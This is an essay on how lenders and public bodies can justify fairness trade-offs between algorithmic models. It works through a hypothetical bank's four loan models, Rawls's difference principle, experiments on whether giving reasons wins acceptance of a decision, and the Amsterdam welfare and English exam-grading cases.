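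Changes to loan terms do have a legal advantage, because the bank can offer them to everyone. Green points out that setting a different risk threshold for one race would often break American discrimination law.

The bank could also decide not to automate. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. If research on defaults gave a similar result, the bank should stop making some loans, whether a person or a model assesses the applicants. But if the bank is worried only about unequal error rates, abandoning the model may not help. Loan officers have true and false positive rates too, and Narayanan notes that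 bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions.

### Who can act on this advice

When Green presented his criticisms to other data scientists, they most often asked, "How do I do that?" His book is his answer, but how far it guides them depends on what they control. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, recounts a project in Boston, where the emergency services wanted ambulances to arrive faster. Green found that many callouts were for people who needed social services more than urgent medical care. He and the emergency services proposed a separate community assistance team, which gave those people better help and freed ambulances for emergencies. This worked because his partners could create a team, whereas in Memphis the city could not pay for what the model recommended.

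A developer at the bank may control only the cutoff. Under North's conditions, a principle guides only people who can do what it requires, so "offer gentler terms" guides the directors and "reduce the gap in repayment" guides a legislature, but neither helps the developer choose a cutoff. The developer can still find out what happens to borrowers who default, show the directors a table like the one above, or refuse to build the model. Green wants universities to teach computer scientists that they can refuse. This does guide them, though an employee who refuses may lose her job to someone who builds the model anyway.

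Even for the directors, Green's advice is less definite than Buijsman would like. His questions help them notice possible reforms, but don't determine whether gentler terms are better than support, or how much profit to give up for either. Green does give them a reason to act, which is that the disparity comes from a hierarchy and helps sustain it. But a libertarian director may deny that this gives the bank a duty to act, so the dispute between theories of justice returns.

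Narayanan would leave part of that dispute to democratic politics. In 2016, reporters found that Amazon's free same-day delivery was available to less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white residents. Narayanan thinks Amazon's approach was unjust, but he thinks the public, not scholars, should decide how much of the country's past injustice a company must remedy.

### What to do in the meantime

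Defenders of theories like Buijsman's can reply that the bank will have to decide on loan applications long before anyone has reformed schools or wages. If it keeps using Model 1 in the meantime, it is still choosing between the models. If it stops lending, it turns away all 1,300 people who would repay. Green's method is weakest here, because it returns to formal measures only when neither of his concerns about hierarchy applies. When either one does, the method provides no way to choose a model while reform is under way.

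One answer is that improving the model can delay reform. Narayanan calls fairness work on a tool that itself distracts from a broken institution "a bandage for a bandage". Companies that sell hiring software, for example, advertise that it has passed bias audits but avoid independent tests of whether it predicts who will do the job well. But Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent larger ones. Without evidence that they do, the risk of delay is a weak reason to leave repayers in B with a worse model.

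A better answer is that some reforms need not wait, since the bank may be able to change its loan terms about as quickly as it can replace a model. Its choice tomorrow would then be between combinations of models and terms. The panel would still have to compare these combinations and have reasons to prefer one. If the two reforms cost the same, the difference principle favours Model 2 with gentler terms, which gives B 280 units of welfare.

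Narayanan's essay gives some support to comparing options in this way. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, and that they discover what they care about by choosing between specific policies. The directors may not know how much profit they would give up to protect borrowers until they see what each combination costs.

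When the bank cannot change a disparity, it has to choose a model and accept the risk that the choice becomes permanent. It could reduce that risk by planning for the model's retirement, as Green's workflow requires. For instance, the directors might adopt Model 2 for two years and agree to renew it only after publishing what happened to the borrowers who defaulted.

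## Whether society accepts a trade-off that comes without reasons

A bank that publishes how its borrowers fared also gives the public something to object to. Buijsman thinks a bank with no reasons for its trade-off would then be in trouble. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A bare selection procedure gives no normative reason for the trade-off it selects.
2. A trade-off that someone chose without a normative reason is hard to defend.
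3. Society may well not accept a trade-off that is hard to defend.
4. So a bank that relies on a bare selection procedure risks society not accepting its trade-off.

The first two premises hold almost by definition, except in real ties, where the bank can defend choosing arbitrarily. The third is a prediction about how people behave, so it needs evidence.

If "accept" means "have good reason to accept", the third premise is false. Suppose the bank uses Model 1 only because its supplier delivered it, and that a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. Model 1 is then the best of the four for B. People in B have a good reason to accept it, although the bank could not tell them what that reason is. A trade-off can therefore be acceptable for reasons that the bank does not have and so cannot give in its defence.

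The premise has to be about acceptance, so showing that people like explanations is not enough. If a meaningless explanation works as well as a good one, the bank does not need a theory of justice to win acceptance. The explanation also has to be about the trade-off. "Your debts are too high for your income" explains a refusal, but the bank could give that explanation under any of the four models.

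### Reasons when the decision stays the same

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested four kinds of reason on 4,250 people in Germany, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and education. Participants read official replies to an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who wanted to join a master's course. Each reply gave one kind of reason or none. An official had signed some replies, and an automated system had produced the others. Participants then rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

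The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating, compared with no reason.

| Reason given | Example from the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres, close to home and on the date requested | +0.34 | +0.48 |
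| Rule and what would have changed the result | Centres further away might have had a place | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause of the result | The chosen centres have no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The decision was the same whichever reason the letter gave, so a better outcome cannot explain these differences. Specific reasons also made people less wary of automation. People rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones when the letter gave no specific reason, but only about 0.2 points fairer when it did.

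This is good evidence that reasons make decisions seem fairer, but Buijsman needs more than this. The mother learns nothing from a mention of "applicable regulations", since she would expect a public authority to follow its regulations anyway. Yet for automated decisions, mentioning them had about a quarter of the effect of the most informative letter. For human decisions about university places, people even rated decisions as fairer with this empty reason than with the general rule.

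The specific reasons are also the wrong kind for his argument. The mother learns that the centres she chose are full, but not why the authority puts closeness to home first, or whether it should. A bank that set its cutoff with arbitrary weights could send an equally specific letter, telling an applicant that she would have qualified with a smaller debt. On this evidence, she would probably think the refusal fairer because of the letter, but she still wouldn't know why the bank chose Model 1 over Model 2.

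In earlier work on public decisions, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) also found that people are more willing to accept how officials made a decision if they can see the reasoning behind it. Officials could achieve this by carefully explaining a decision made in private. Opening the whole process to the public increased acceptance further only when the discussion came close to an ideal of respectful and rational argument. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, the same researchers call it naïve to expect transparency to increase legitimacy in any straightforward way.

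So the bank may not need to publish the minutes of its directors' meetings. An explanation it writes afterwards may leave out the directors' real motives, which matters for judging their honesty. But a consideration can count in favour of Model 2 even if it did not motivate them.

Explanations may also work best alongside other safeguards. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) found that people were more willing to accept government algorithms that came with a combination of explanations, advance notice, a chance to be heard and human involvement. People who ask for a hearing presumably want to be able to change the decision as well as understand it.

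### The effect of getting what one wants

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it was the one they had wanted. A study of whether giving reasons makes a decision more acceptable therefore has to separate the effect of the reasons from that of the outcome.

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, ran an experiment with 929 people in Germany. Participants stated their preferences for work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. What appeared to be an AI system then allocated these among them and 40 others, but the others did not exist, and the researchers decided at random who got what they wanted. Before learning the result, some participants read no explanation, some read a short list of the factors the system had considered,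 and some read a technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

Getting the preferred option had the largest effect on every measure, including perceived fairness, trust and acceptance. The explanations made no detectable difference, even for people who had missed out. For acceptance, the researchers calculated that the data were roughly 300 times more likely if explanations had no effect than if they had one. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how large an effect the researchers allowed for in advance. They used their software's default settings, which allow for a broad range of effect sizes, and this favours a finding of no effect.

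These results conflict less with Henning and Langenbach's than they seem to. The short explanation listed general factors, and the similarly general rule in the daycare letter had a fairly small effect. Nobody learned why they in particular had missed out, and the explanation came before the result, when people had nothing to complain about yet. A specific reason given with a refusal might still help.

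Telling people that a process is fair, without giving reasons, does not seem to make them think it fairer. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in 39 university courses, in which 329 students received topics for presentations or projects. Lecturers in some courses said the allocation process was fair, while the others did not comment. Students who believed that an AI had allocated the topics rated overall fairness at 3.78 out of 5 with the assurance and 3.66 without it. Those who believed the lecturer had done it gave ratings of 3.79 with the assurance and 3.77 without it. The data were about five times more likely if the assurance had no effect than if it had one.

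Students who were happier with their topic thought the process much fairer. This is weaker evidence about outcomes than the earlier experiment, because the students rated how favourable their own topics were. Some may have liked their topic more because they already thought the process fair. The assurance was also not a reason, since it did not explain what made the process fair.

If outcomes matter this much, the bank could win acceptance by lending to more people. Across both groups, Model 1 approves 1,110 of the 2,000 applicants and Model 4 approves 1,520. A bank that wanted as many satisfied applicants as possible on the day of the decision would choose Model 4. But Model 4 does group B more harm than good if defaults are harmful enough. Some of the applicants who default would presumably also change their minds about the bank later, and these experiments don't measure that because they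 record only first reactions.

### Reactions to fairness trade-offs

Daycare places and presentation topics involve no conflict between fairness measures. Other studies ask people directly about trade-offs like the bank's.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions on mortgages, jobs, health insurance and prison sentences. On the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour them but was highly incorrect. In the mortgage scenario, 43% accepted strong bias for the sake of accuracy and another 32% accepted moderate bias. In the other scenarios, between 68% and 80% put accuracy first.

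The survey is weak evidence that the public would accept Model 2, the bank's most accurate model, without further argument. Participants had to give up a lot of accuracy to get fairness, whereas the bank's models differ in accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and nobody would call Model 4 "highly incorrect" beside Model 2. The survey also used hair colour to represent bias, and brunettes have no history of exclusion from mortgages. Bosri and colleagues also found that participants often regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one, so some of those who chose accuracy may have thought they were choosing fairness as well.

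People can prefer one automated system to another without finding either acceptable. In the mortgage scenario, only 46% of participants found automated decisions acceptable, compared with 73% for human decisions.

How people ranked fairness also depended on the setting. When the choice was between fairness and the privacy of people in the system's training data, 76% put fairness first in hiring, but 60% put privacy first in mortgages. Privacy here meant that an employee could not tell that someone's data was in the training set. A bank therefore cannot assume that people will accept a trade-off from it just because they accept it from an employer.

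Beliefs about the cause of a disparity also matter. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate and one trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original difference.

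When participants saw no difference between the groups' separate models, or had no information about it, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a difference, they often thought it fairer to keep it. They were more tolerant of the difference if they thought one group's cancers were harder to predict, and less tolerant if they blamed unbalanced data. The sample was small and came largely from a university computing department, student residences and data science groups, so the results are weak evidence about society at large. But they suggest that the bank would have to explain what causes a gap, because people who think B's lower repayment rate reflects incomes may tolerate a gap that they would reject if they thought the bank's records were biased.

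Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a normative reason in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. They asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms that help decide whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group, one that gave priority to historically marginalised groups, or one that gave priority to historically privileged groups. Some first read two paragraphs explaining that decisions in the field had long been unjust to certain groups, which is the usual reason for giving those groups priority.

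The explanation did not change how fair people thought any of the algorithms were, how much they trusted them, or whether they supported them. In hiring, liberals rated priority for marginalised groups as positively as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as priority for privileged groups. In bail decisions, opinion divided by race instead. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they differ on who, if anyone, is marginalised.

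On this evidence, if the bank adopted a lower cutoff for B than for A and cited past discrimination as its reason, it would persuade few people who did not already agree. But the test was limited, because the paragraphs named no particular group and participants read them as background before they knew what the algorithm did. An employer who offered the same facts as its reason for a specific policy might persuade more people.

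People may be easier to influence when they make the choice themselves. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025) found that people given an ethical framework based on the benefits and harms of decisions chose different fairness measures than people without one did. This suggests that theories can guide action, but it does not show that a refused applicant would accept a choice the bank made with the same framework.

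### Whether unfair decisions provoke opposition

Buijsman's third premise also assumes that people notice and react when a decision is hard to defend, but they may not. Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2018), in *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice*, used two survey experiments to study when people speak out against public decisions. People were least inclined to object when the process was fair and highly transparent. But when the process was unfair, more transparency did not make them more inclined to object.

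A bank with a good process therefore has something to gain from openness, while a bank with a bad one may have less to fear than the premise suggests. But silence doesn't always mean acceptance, because someone who thinks a decision is unfair may also think complaining is pointless, especially if the complaint would go through the same unfair process.

Experiments like these last a few minutes, and the participants have nothing at stake. Two public algorithms show what can happen when the decisions are real and the algorithms' designers have given reasons.

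### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Guo and Geiger (2025) report in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* that the city thought it could break a decade-long trend of discriminatory algorithms.

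A "positive" here is a flag, which no applicant wants. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model produced these results:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
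| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch citizens by the second measure and harder on everyone else by the others. The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation harms people, so the groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the second as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

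This is a normative reason of the kind Buijsman asks for, but it does not fully support the measure. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the others. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in her application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The city would have needed the fourth measure to equalize the risk for such applicants.

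The city then gave different weights to Western and non-Western applicants in the training data. In tests, this removed most of the difference in false positive shares between the two groups but made the model less fair to full-time parents. In a live pilot between June and August 2023, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the existing process at finding applications that needed one. In November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

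The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare, had objected to the project. But the city stopped because of the pilot's results, so the case is not evidence that the public rejected its reasons. It shows instead that a good reason for a fairness measure does not justify using a model that fails to do what the reason requires. The reason was still useful, because the city had said that wrongful investigations should fall evenly on different groups, and the pilot showed that they did not.

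### England's exam grades

In 2020, the public in England rejected an algorithm for setting exam grades. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, and Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in other years. So it used a model that calculated a set of grades for each school, mainly from that school's recent results, and assigned them to pupils in the order teachers had ranked them.

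About 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places, were lower than teachers had predicted. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions because the model was unreliable for them, and such classes are more common in private schools. Ofqual had consulted the public on its aims in the spring and published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, but pupils still protested. Four days later, the government let them use their teachers' grades where those were higher.

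So publishing a rationale did not secure acceptance, but this rationale had a serious gap. Keeping grades comparable from year to year is a good reason to limit how many pupils nationally get the top grade. It is a much weaker reason to deny that grade to an outstanding pupil whose school has rarely produced top grades. She could fairly object that her grade depended on how earlier pupils had done, and that no amount of work would have changed it. A long technical report could explain how her grade was calculated, but that would not make it easier to justify.

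The outcome may have mattered just as much. Pupils knew, or could soon find out, what their teachers had predicted, so a lower grade felt like a loss. The government then ended the dispute by giving better grades to nearly everyone who had complained. Teachers' grades were also open to objection, since pupils with strict teachers lost out to pupils with generous ones, but they provoked far less protest. We cannot tell from this case how pupils would have reacted to a better reason for the same disappointing grades, or to a bad reason for higher ones.

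### What survives of the argument

As a general prediction, the third premise is too strong. People rate decisions as fairer when they are given a reason, even an empty one, and they care strongly about whether they got what they wanted. If the bank wanted only acceptance, writing more specific letters and approving more people would help more than studying theories of justice.

Buijsman could fairly reply that he wrote only of a risk. A weaker prediction is plausible, that good reasons help most once someone challenges the bank with the figures. A newspaper might report how much more often Model 1 refuses repayers in B than in A. The bank could answer if it had chosen the model to protect people in B from harmful loans, but not if it had merely set some weights. The exam case fits this prediction, since Ofqual could explain why grades should not rise but had no good answer for the outstanding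 pupil. It is not much evidence, though, because it is only one case and so many people also lost out in it.

The argument is stronger if its third premise is a moral claim instead of a prediction about what people will do. The premise could be that a bank owes the people disadvantaged by its trade-off a good reason for choosing it. A bank that relies only on a selection procedure then fails its applicants even if none of them complains. This premise is closely related to the idea of public justification. A libertarian lender might deny that a bank owes refused applicants such a reason, but no experiment on perceived fairness could refute the premise. It also explains what is wrong with the empty reason in the daycare letter, which makes people more content with a decision without giving them better grounds for accepting it.

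Researchers could still test the weaker prediction, since none of these experiments gave people who had been turned down competing justifications for the trade-off itself. They could tell one group of refused applicants that the bank uses Model 1 because it protects B from harmful loans, tell another that the bank uses it because a supplier delivered it, and give a third no explanation. They could then show all three groups the newspaper's figures and ask whether they still accepted the decision. If good reasons protect a trade-off from criticism, acceptance should fall least in the first group.

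## How competing theories can be compared

An experiment like that could show which justification people accept, but not which one is better. To find that out, the bank has to compare the methods and theories behind them. Buijsman compares rival approaches by asking whether each one determines what to do and explains why. He considers the decision tree of Ruf and Detyniecki, methods that calculate the Pareto frontier, the six steps that Lee, Floridi and Singh set out in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021), and the moral scoring of Loi and Christen. The table compares these methods and his own account on the same two questions.

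| | Does it settle the choice? | Does it supply reasons? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The measure, but not how much accuracy to give up | Only those the user brings | Puts the questions in order |
| Frontier methods | No, they only shorten the list | No | Useful once a theory has fixed the objectives |
| Six steps with ethics indicators | No, the last step relies on the lender's own values | Yes, but with no way to weigh them | Reasons without a ranking |
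| Moral scoring | Yes, once someone supplies the numbers | Yes, but none for the numbers | A ranking with unexplained weights |
| Rawlsian account | Yes, given estimates of welfare | Yes | Meets both demands if Rawls is right |

The first four verdicts are close to Buijsman's, except that he calls the tree clearly action-guiding, which is true only for choosing a measure.

A lender can have plenty of relevant information and still not know which algorithm to choose. Lee and her co-authors discuss a comparison of five mortgage-lending algorithms on two measures, the total value of the loans and the share of Black applicants refused. A random forest did better than naive Bayes on both. But CART produced $15.6 million more in loans than logistic regression, equivalent to 103 median-value loans, and refused Black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often. Lee and her co-authors say that choice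 depends on the lender's priorities, and suggest that the analysis could help justify the decision to a regulator. It could justify rejecting naive Bayes. But the lender could show the regulator the same figures whether it chose CART or logistic regression, so they don't justify either choice over the other.

Buijsman's two questions can be used to identify incomplete methods, but not to rank complete theories. A utilitarian could develop an equally detailed account of lending, on which the bank should choose the model that produces the most welfare because everyone's welfare counts equally. This account would also pass Buijsman's test, since it would settle the choice and give a reason for it.

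### The choice of Rawls

Buijsman introduces Rawls's theory as one of the most influential accounts of distributive justice. If a bank defended a fairness measure by calling it influential, he could fairly object that this does not make it the right measure. Influence is some evidence that a theory has stood up to criticism, but utilitarianism has also been very influential.

He later gives a better reason, which is that the difference principle matches a main aim of research on algorithmic fairness, to protect vulnerable groups from harm. But prioritarians and many sufficientarians share that aim, so it does not support Rawls's theory over theirs.

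Buijsman could reply that he only claims to show what follows if Rawls is right. He says his account should not be the ultimate guide and asks others to work out rival theories. This is a sensible way for philosophers to divide the work. But a bank that refuses someone a loan because of the difference principle is relying on the principle itself, and the applicant can ask why the bank chose it.

Any justification seems to need another. The bank defends its model by pointing to the welfare of the worst-off, and defends its concern for the worst-off by citing Rawls. It then needs a reason to accept Rawls's theory, and a reason to accept that reason.

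*Measuring the right thing*, which Buijsman co-wrote, distinguishes the concept of fairness from particular conceptions of it, such as Rawls's, and recommends using the conception that best serves the concept's purpose in a given setting. Insurance is one of its examples. If the purpose of insurance is to share costs, people might share all risks equally, as some health insurance does by charging everyone the same premium. Or only people who face similar risks might share the cost of bad luck, as in car insurance. These are different conceptions of fairness, and an insurer needs different measures to check them.

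This helps where people agree on what the concept is for. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the general purpose of fairness is to guide how people treat one another, and so promote social harmony and trust. This purpose is too broad to select the difference principle. It could even favour Model 4, since people trust decisions more when they get what they want. Someone might reply that such trust would be misplaced, but that reply uses a view about fairness to decide the concept's purpose. The purpose was meant to help choose between such views. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do not argue that Rawls's conception serves the purpose best, and leave that question to the wider debate about distributive justice.

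### Reflective equilibrium

Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that a regress of reasons can end in two ways. Foundationalists think that some beliefs need no support from others, while coherentists think that beliefs can support one another. Reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person who uses it adjusts both her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree. Most philosophers read the method as a form of coherentism.

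Suppose a director starts with the principle that people who would repay should have equal chances of a loan, which selects Model 3. She then learns that a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, so the loans under Model 3 would leave group B no better off than no loans. She is confident that this would not be fair to B. She can give up that judgement or limit her principle to lending that does more good than harm. If she limits it, she has to test the new version on other cases, such as a borrower who understands the risk and wants to take it.

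Rawls thought that only considered judgements should enter this process. The people making them must be well informed, calm and motivated to decide correctly, and they must not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Directors whose bonuses depend on profits do not meet the last condition, nor do applicants waiting for a loan. Both groups might make better judgements if they were asked about an imaginary bank.

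Narrow reflective equilibrium only makes a person's existing judgements consistent. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could consider them all, and Rawls compared his theory with only a few familiar alternatives. A bank could likewise apply several principles to the same four models. The comparison would give it a better reason for adopting Rawls's principles than their influence.

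The philosopher Norman Daniels added that background theories need independent support. If a director estimates the harm of default to be high because she is sure that Model 1 is right, she cannot use that estimate as further evidence for Model 1. The estimate has to be based on what happens to borrowers.

Critics object that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be false or prejudiced. Knight replies that judgements that have survived a wide range of arguments are usually more credible than unexamined ones, though he accepts that people who start with very unreasonable views may end up with unreasonable ones. Judgements can also depend on presentation. In one study, the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers, and expertise did not reduce the effect. A director might react differently to a model's approval rates than to its refusal rates, so she should see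 both.

Two directors may also reach different equilibria. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends that they trace where they diverged and ask whether either made a mistake. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. This answers the charge that each director was arbitrary, but it leaves the bank with two different recommendations.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) turns the method into a procedure for groups. The parties go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and technical, financial or legal considerations until nobody would have to make an unpalatable compromise to endorse the result. This gives a veto to whoever finds compromise hardest, so a shareholder who found lower profits unpalatable could block Model 2 without a good argument. The paper also suggests that the parties imagine not knowing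 their own place in society. That would make them more impartial, but the device is Rawls's own, so a bank could hardly cite the result as independent support for his theory.

### Agreement, public justification and pluralism

The bank does not need to know which theory is correct if all the theories select the same model. But agreement is good evidence only if the theories reach it in different ways. If we ignore the bank's profits, utilitarianism and the difference principle always agree about the four models, because all four treat A the same way and only B's welfare varies. The two theories would disagree if the list included a model that helped A a great deal and harmed B a little.

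Public justification would stop the regress at reasons that all reasonable people can accept. It changes the question from whether Rawls is right to whether the bank may apply his theory to people who reject it. But someone has to decide who counts as reasonable, and that decision needs a defence too.

*Ethical theories as methods of ethics* (2021) questions whether we should look for the correct theory. It argues that theories such as consequentialism are flexible enough to fit many moral views, so we should treat them as ways of thinking about hard problems, not as true or false. Different theories may then suit different problems. Buijsman already does something similar by using one of Rawls's principles for jobs and another for loans. The bank would still need a reason to think that the difference principle suits lending, but it could look for one in the features of lending without defending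 a complete theory of morality.

None of these replies ends the regress, but a reason can be good without a complete chain of reasons behind it. Trials showing that a drug works can give a doctor good reason to prescribe it, even if philosophers still disagree about why trials are reliable. Likewise, the gap in Buijsman's account does not make his reasons worthless. But the account does lack a comparison with its rivals.

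### Five tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that moral theories should be simple, coherent, deep in their explanations, consistent with our considered judgements, and applicable. A bank choosing between theories needs something more specific. Each of the following tests includes what would count as failing it:

- Determinacy: a theory fails if the bank could know all the facts and still not know which models are acceptable.
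- Information: it fails if it depends on facts that the bank could not discover with reasonable effort.
- Stability: it fails if a small error in an estimate could change the verdict and do serious damage.
- Fit: it fails if it conflicts with a judgement about a case that we would keep after hearing the best arguments against it.
- Ranking: it fails if it condemns every available option and gives no way to choose the least bad.

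The next table shows the verdicts on the four models. As before, h is the harm of a default, on a scale where a repaid loan is worth 1. The smallest-complaint rule selects the model that minimizes the largest complaint of any kind of applicant.

| | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference principle | Model 4 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| Smallest-complaint rule | Model 3 | Model 2 | Model 1 or 2 |
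| Equal true positive rates | Model 3 | Model 3 | Model 3 |
| Equal predictive values, closest match | Model 1 | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| Equalized odds, without exceptions | None | None | None |

### Determinacy and information

A theory deserves little credit for a definite answer unless the answer follows from the theory's reasons. A bank could always select one of the four models by tossing a coin twice, without any theory.

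A theory also does not have to select a single model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theories only distinguish permissible from impermissible actions, so several actions can be right. When h is 2, Models 1 and 2 tie under the smallest-complaint rule. This is still a definite result, because the rule also gives a reason for excluding Models 3 and 4. A tie is a defect only if it comes from ignoring a difference that matters.

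*Fair-Enough AI* is more permissive. It argues that developers should make trade-offs between kinds of fairness as consciously and intentionally as the context allows, and it considers cases where the law gives none of them clear priority. This is a good requirement for the process of choosing, but it is too weak to test the choice itself, because a bank could adopt Model 4 consciously and intentionally while knowing that its loans would leave B worse off.

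Demographic parity needs the least information, since the bank only has to count its approvals. Equal true positive rates require the bank to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid, and the difference principle also requires it to know how loans and refusals affect people's lives. Needing less information does not make demographic parity the better theory, since a coin toss needs none. Needing more counts against a theory only when the missing facts cannot be obtained, and a bank can gather them by following up its borrowers and lending to a small sample of those it would normally refuse.

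### Stability

The difference principle selects Model 2 when h is between 0.56 and 1.6, while the smallest-complaint rule selects it over a wider range, from about 0.53 to 2. The difference principle is therefore more sensitive to mistakes about h, but mistakes near its upper boundary do little harm. If the bank thinks h is 1.5 and it is really 1.7, the bank will choose Model 2, which gives B 210 units of welfare, when Model 1 would have given B 215.

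The lower boundary is more worrying. As h falls from 0.57 to 0.53, the model that the principle selects changes from Model 2 to Model 4. A mistake here leaves B less than 5 units worse off in total, but it determines whether 280 people, many of whom would default, get loans.

The criterion of equal true positive rates selects Model 3 however harmful default is, even if every default would ruin the borrower. This stability is not an advantage, because it comes from ignoring an important harm.

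Moral scoring does worse on this test. In Loi and Christen's insurance example, a modest change in the insurer's confidence in one principle can change which algorithm ranks first. A bank can reduce its uncertainty about h by studying borrowers, but the insurer could not learn from any study how likely prioritarianism is to be true.

### Fit and ranking

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes a case in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If the units are divided equally, everyone gets four and dies, whereas an unequal division could save eight people. Almost everyone would judge that saving eight is better, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would change their minds, so strict equality fails the test of fit in this case.

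The case is also a problem for the rule of making the worst-off individual as well off as possible. The rule favours the equal division if we measure in units, because the worst-off person gets four instead of none, but it favours neither option if we measure in lives, because the worst-off person dies either way. Rawls can avoid this result because his principle concerns social groups, but the case counts against applying the principle to individuals.

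In lending, the judgement hardest to reconcile with the difference principle is that Model 1 is unfair because it refuses repayers in B much more often than repayers in A. Some people will give up this judgement when they learn that, if h is 2, the extra loans under Model 2 would do B more harm than good. Others will say that the refusals, even if they benefit the group, are still unfair to the people who would have repaid. The second response is reasonable, and it points to a real weakness in a principle that adds up welfare within a group. But requiring equal true positive rates has a similar weakness, because when h is 2 it means choosing a model whose defaults cancel out all the good its loans do.

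Hertweck, Heitz and Loi also distinguish theories that set a goal from theories that require us to do as well as possible, a distinction that helps with the test of ranking. Egalitarianism and sufficientarianism set a goal, and we can check whether a distribution meets it without looking at the alternatives. Maximin, prioritarianism and utilitarianism require us to do as well as possible, so we have to compare the available options. Every real lending model makes mistakes, so often no model will satisfy a theory that only sets a goal, just as none satisfies equalized odds here.

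When a system falls short of the ideal, they propose checking how close it comes for individuals and whether the shortfalls fall unfairly on some groups. They think fairness measures are for the second check. Suppose the ideal is that everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. Model 2 then makes the fewest mistakes overall, but it refuses repayers in B more than twice as often as repayers in A. Model 3 refuses repayers in both groups equally often but makes more mistakes overall. The bank can use the two checks to explain what is wrong with each model, but it still has to decide which fault is worse.

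Theories that compare options have the opposite weakness, because they always rank some option first, however bad they all are. If a default did ten times as much harm as a repaid loan did good, all four models would leave B worse off than no lending, but the difference principle would still rank Model 1 first. The bank would notice the problem only if it also compared the models with changing its loans or not lending at all.

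On these tests, the difference principle does better than equalized odds, which cannot rank the models, and better than moral scoring, which depends on numbers that nobody can check. Its advantage over the smallest-complaint rule is much less clear. That rule is more stable around Model 2 and protects small numbers of people from large losses, but it can require the bank to give up large benefits to many people to avoid a slightly worse complaint from a few. To choose between them, a bank must decide whether benefits to many people can outweigh a serious loss to a few.

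### Which disagreements facts can settle

Two directors may accept the difference principle but choose different models because one estimates h at 1 and the other at 2. Better evidence about borrowers could settle their disagreement. The bank could also find out how many of the people it refused would have repaid, whether they found credit elsewhere, and how much gentler terms would reduce the harm of default.

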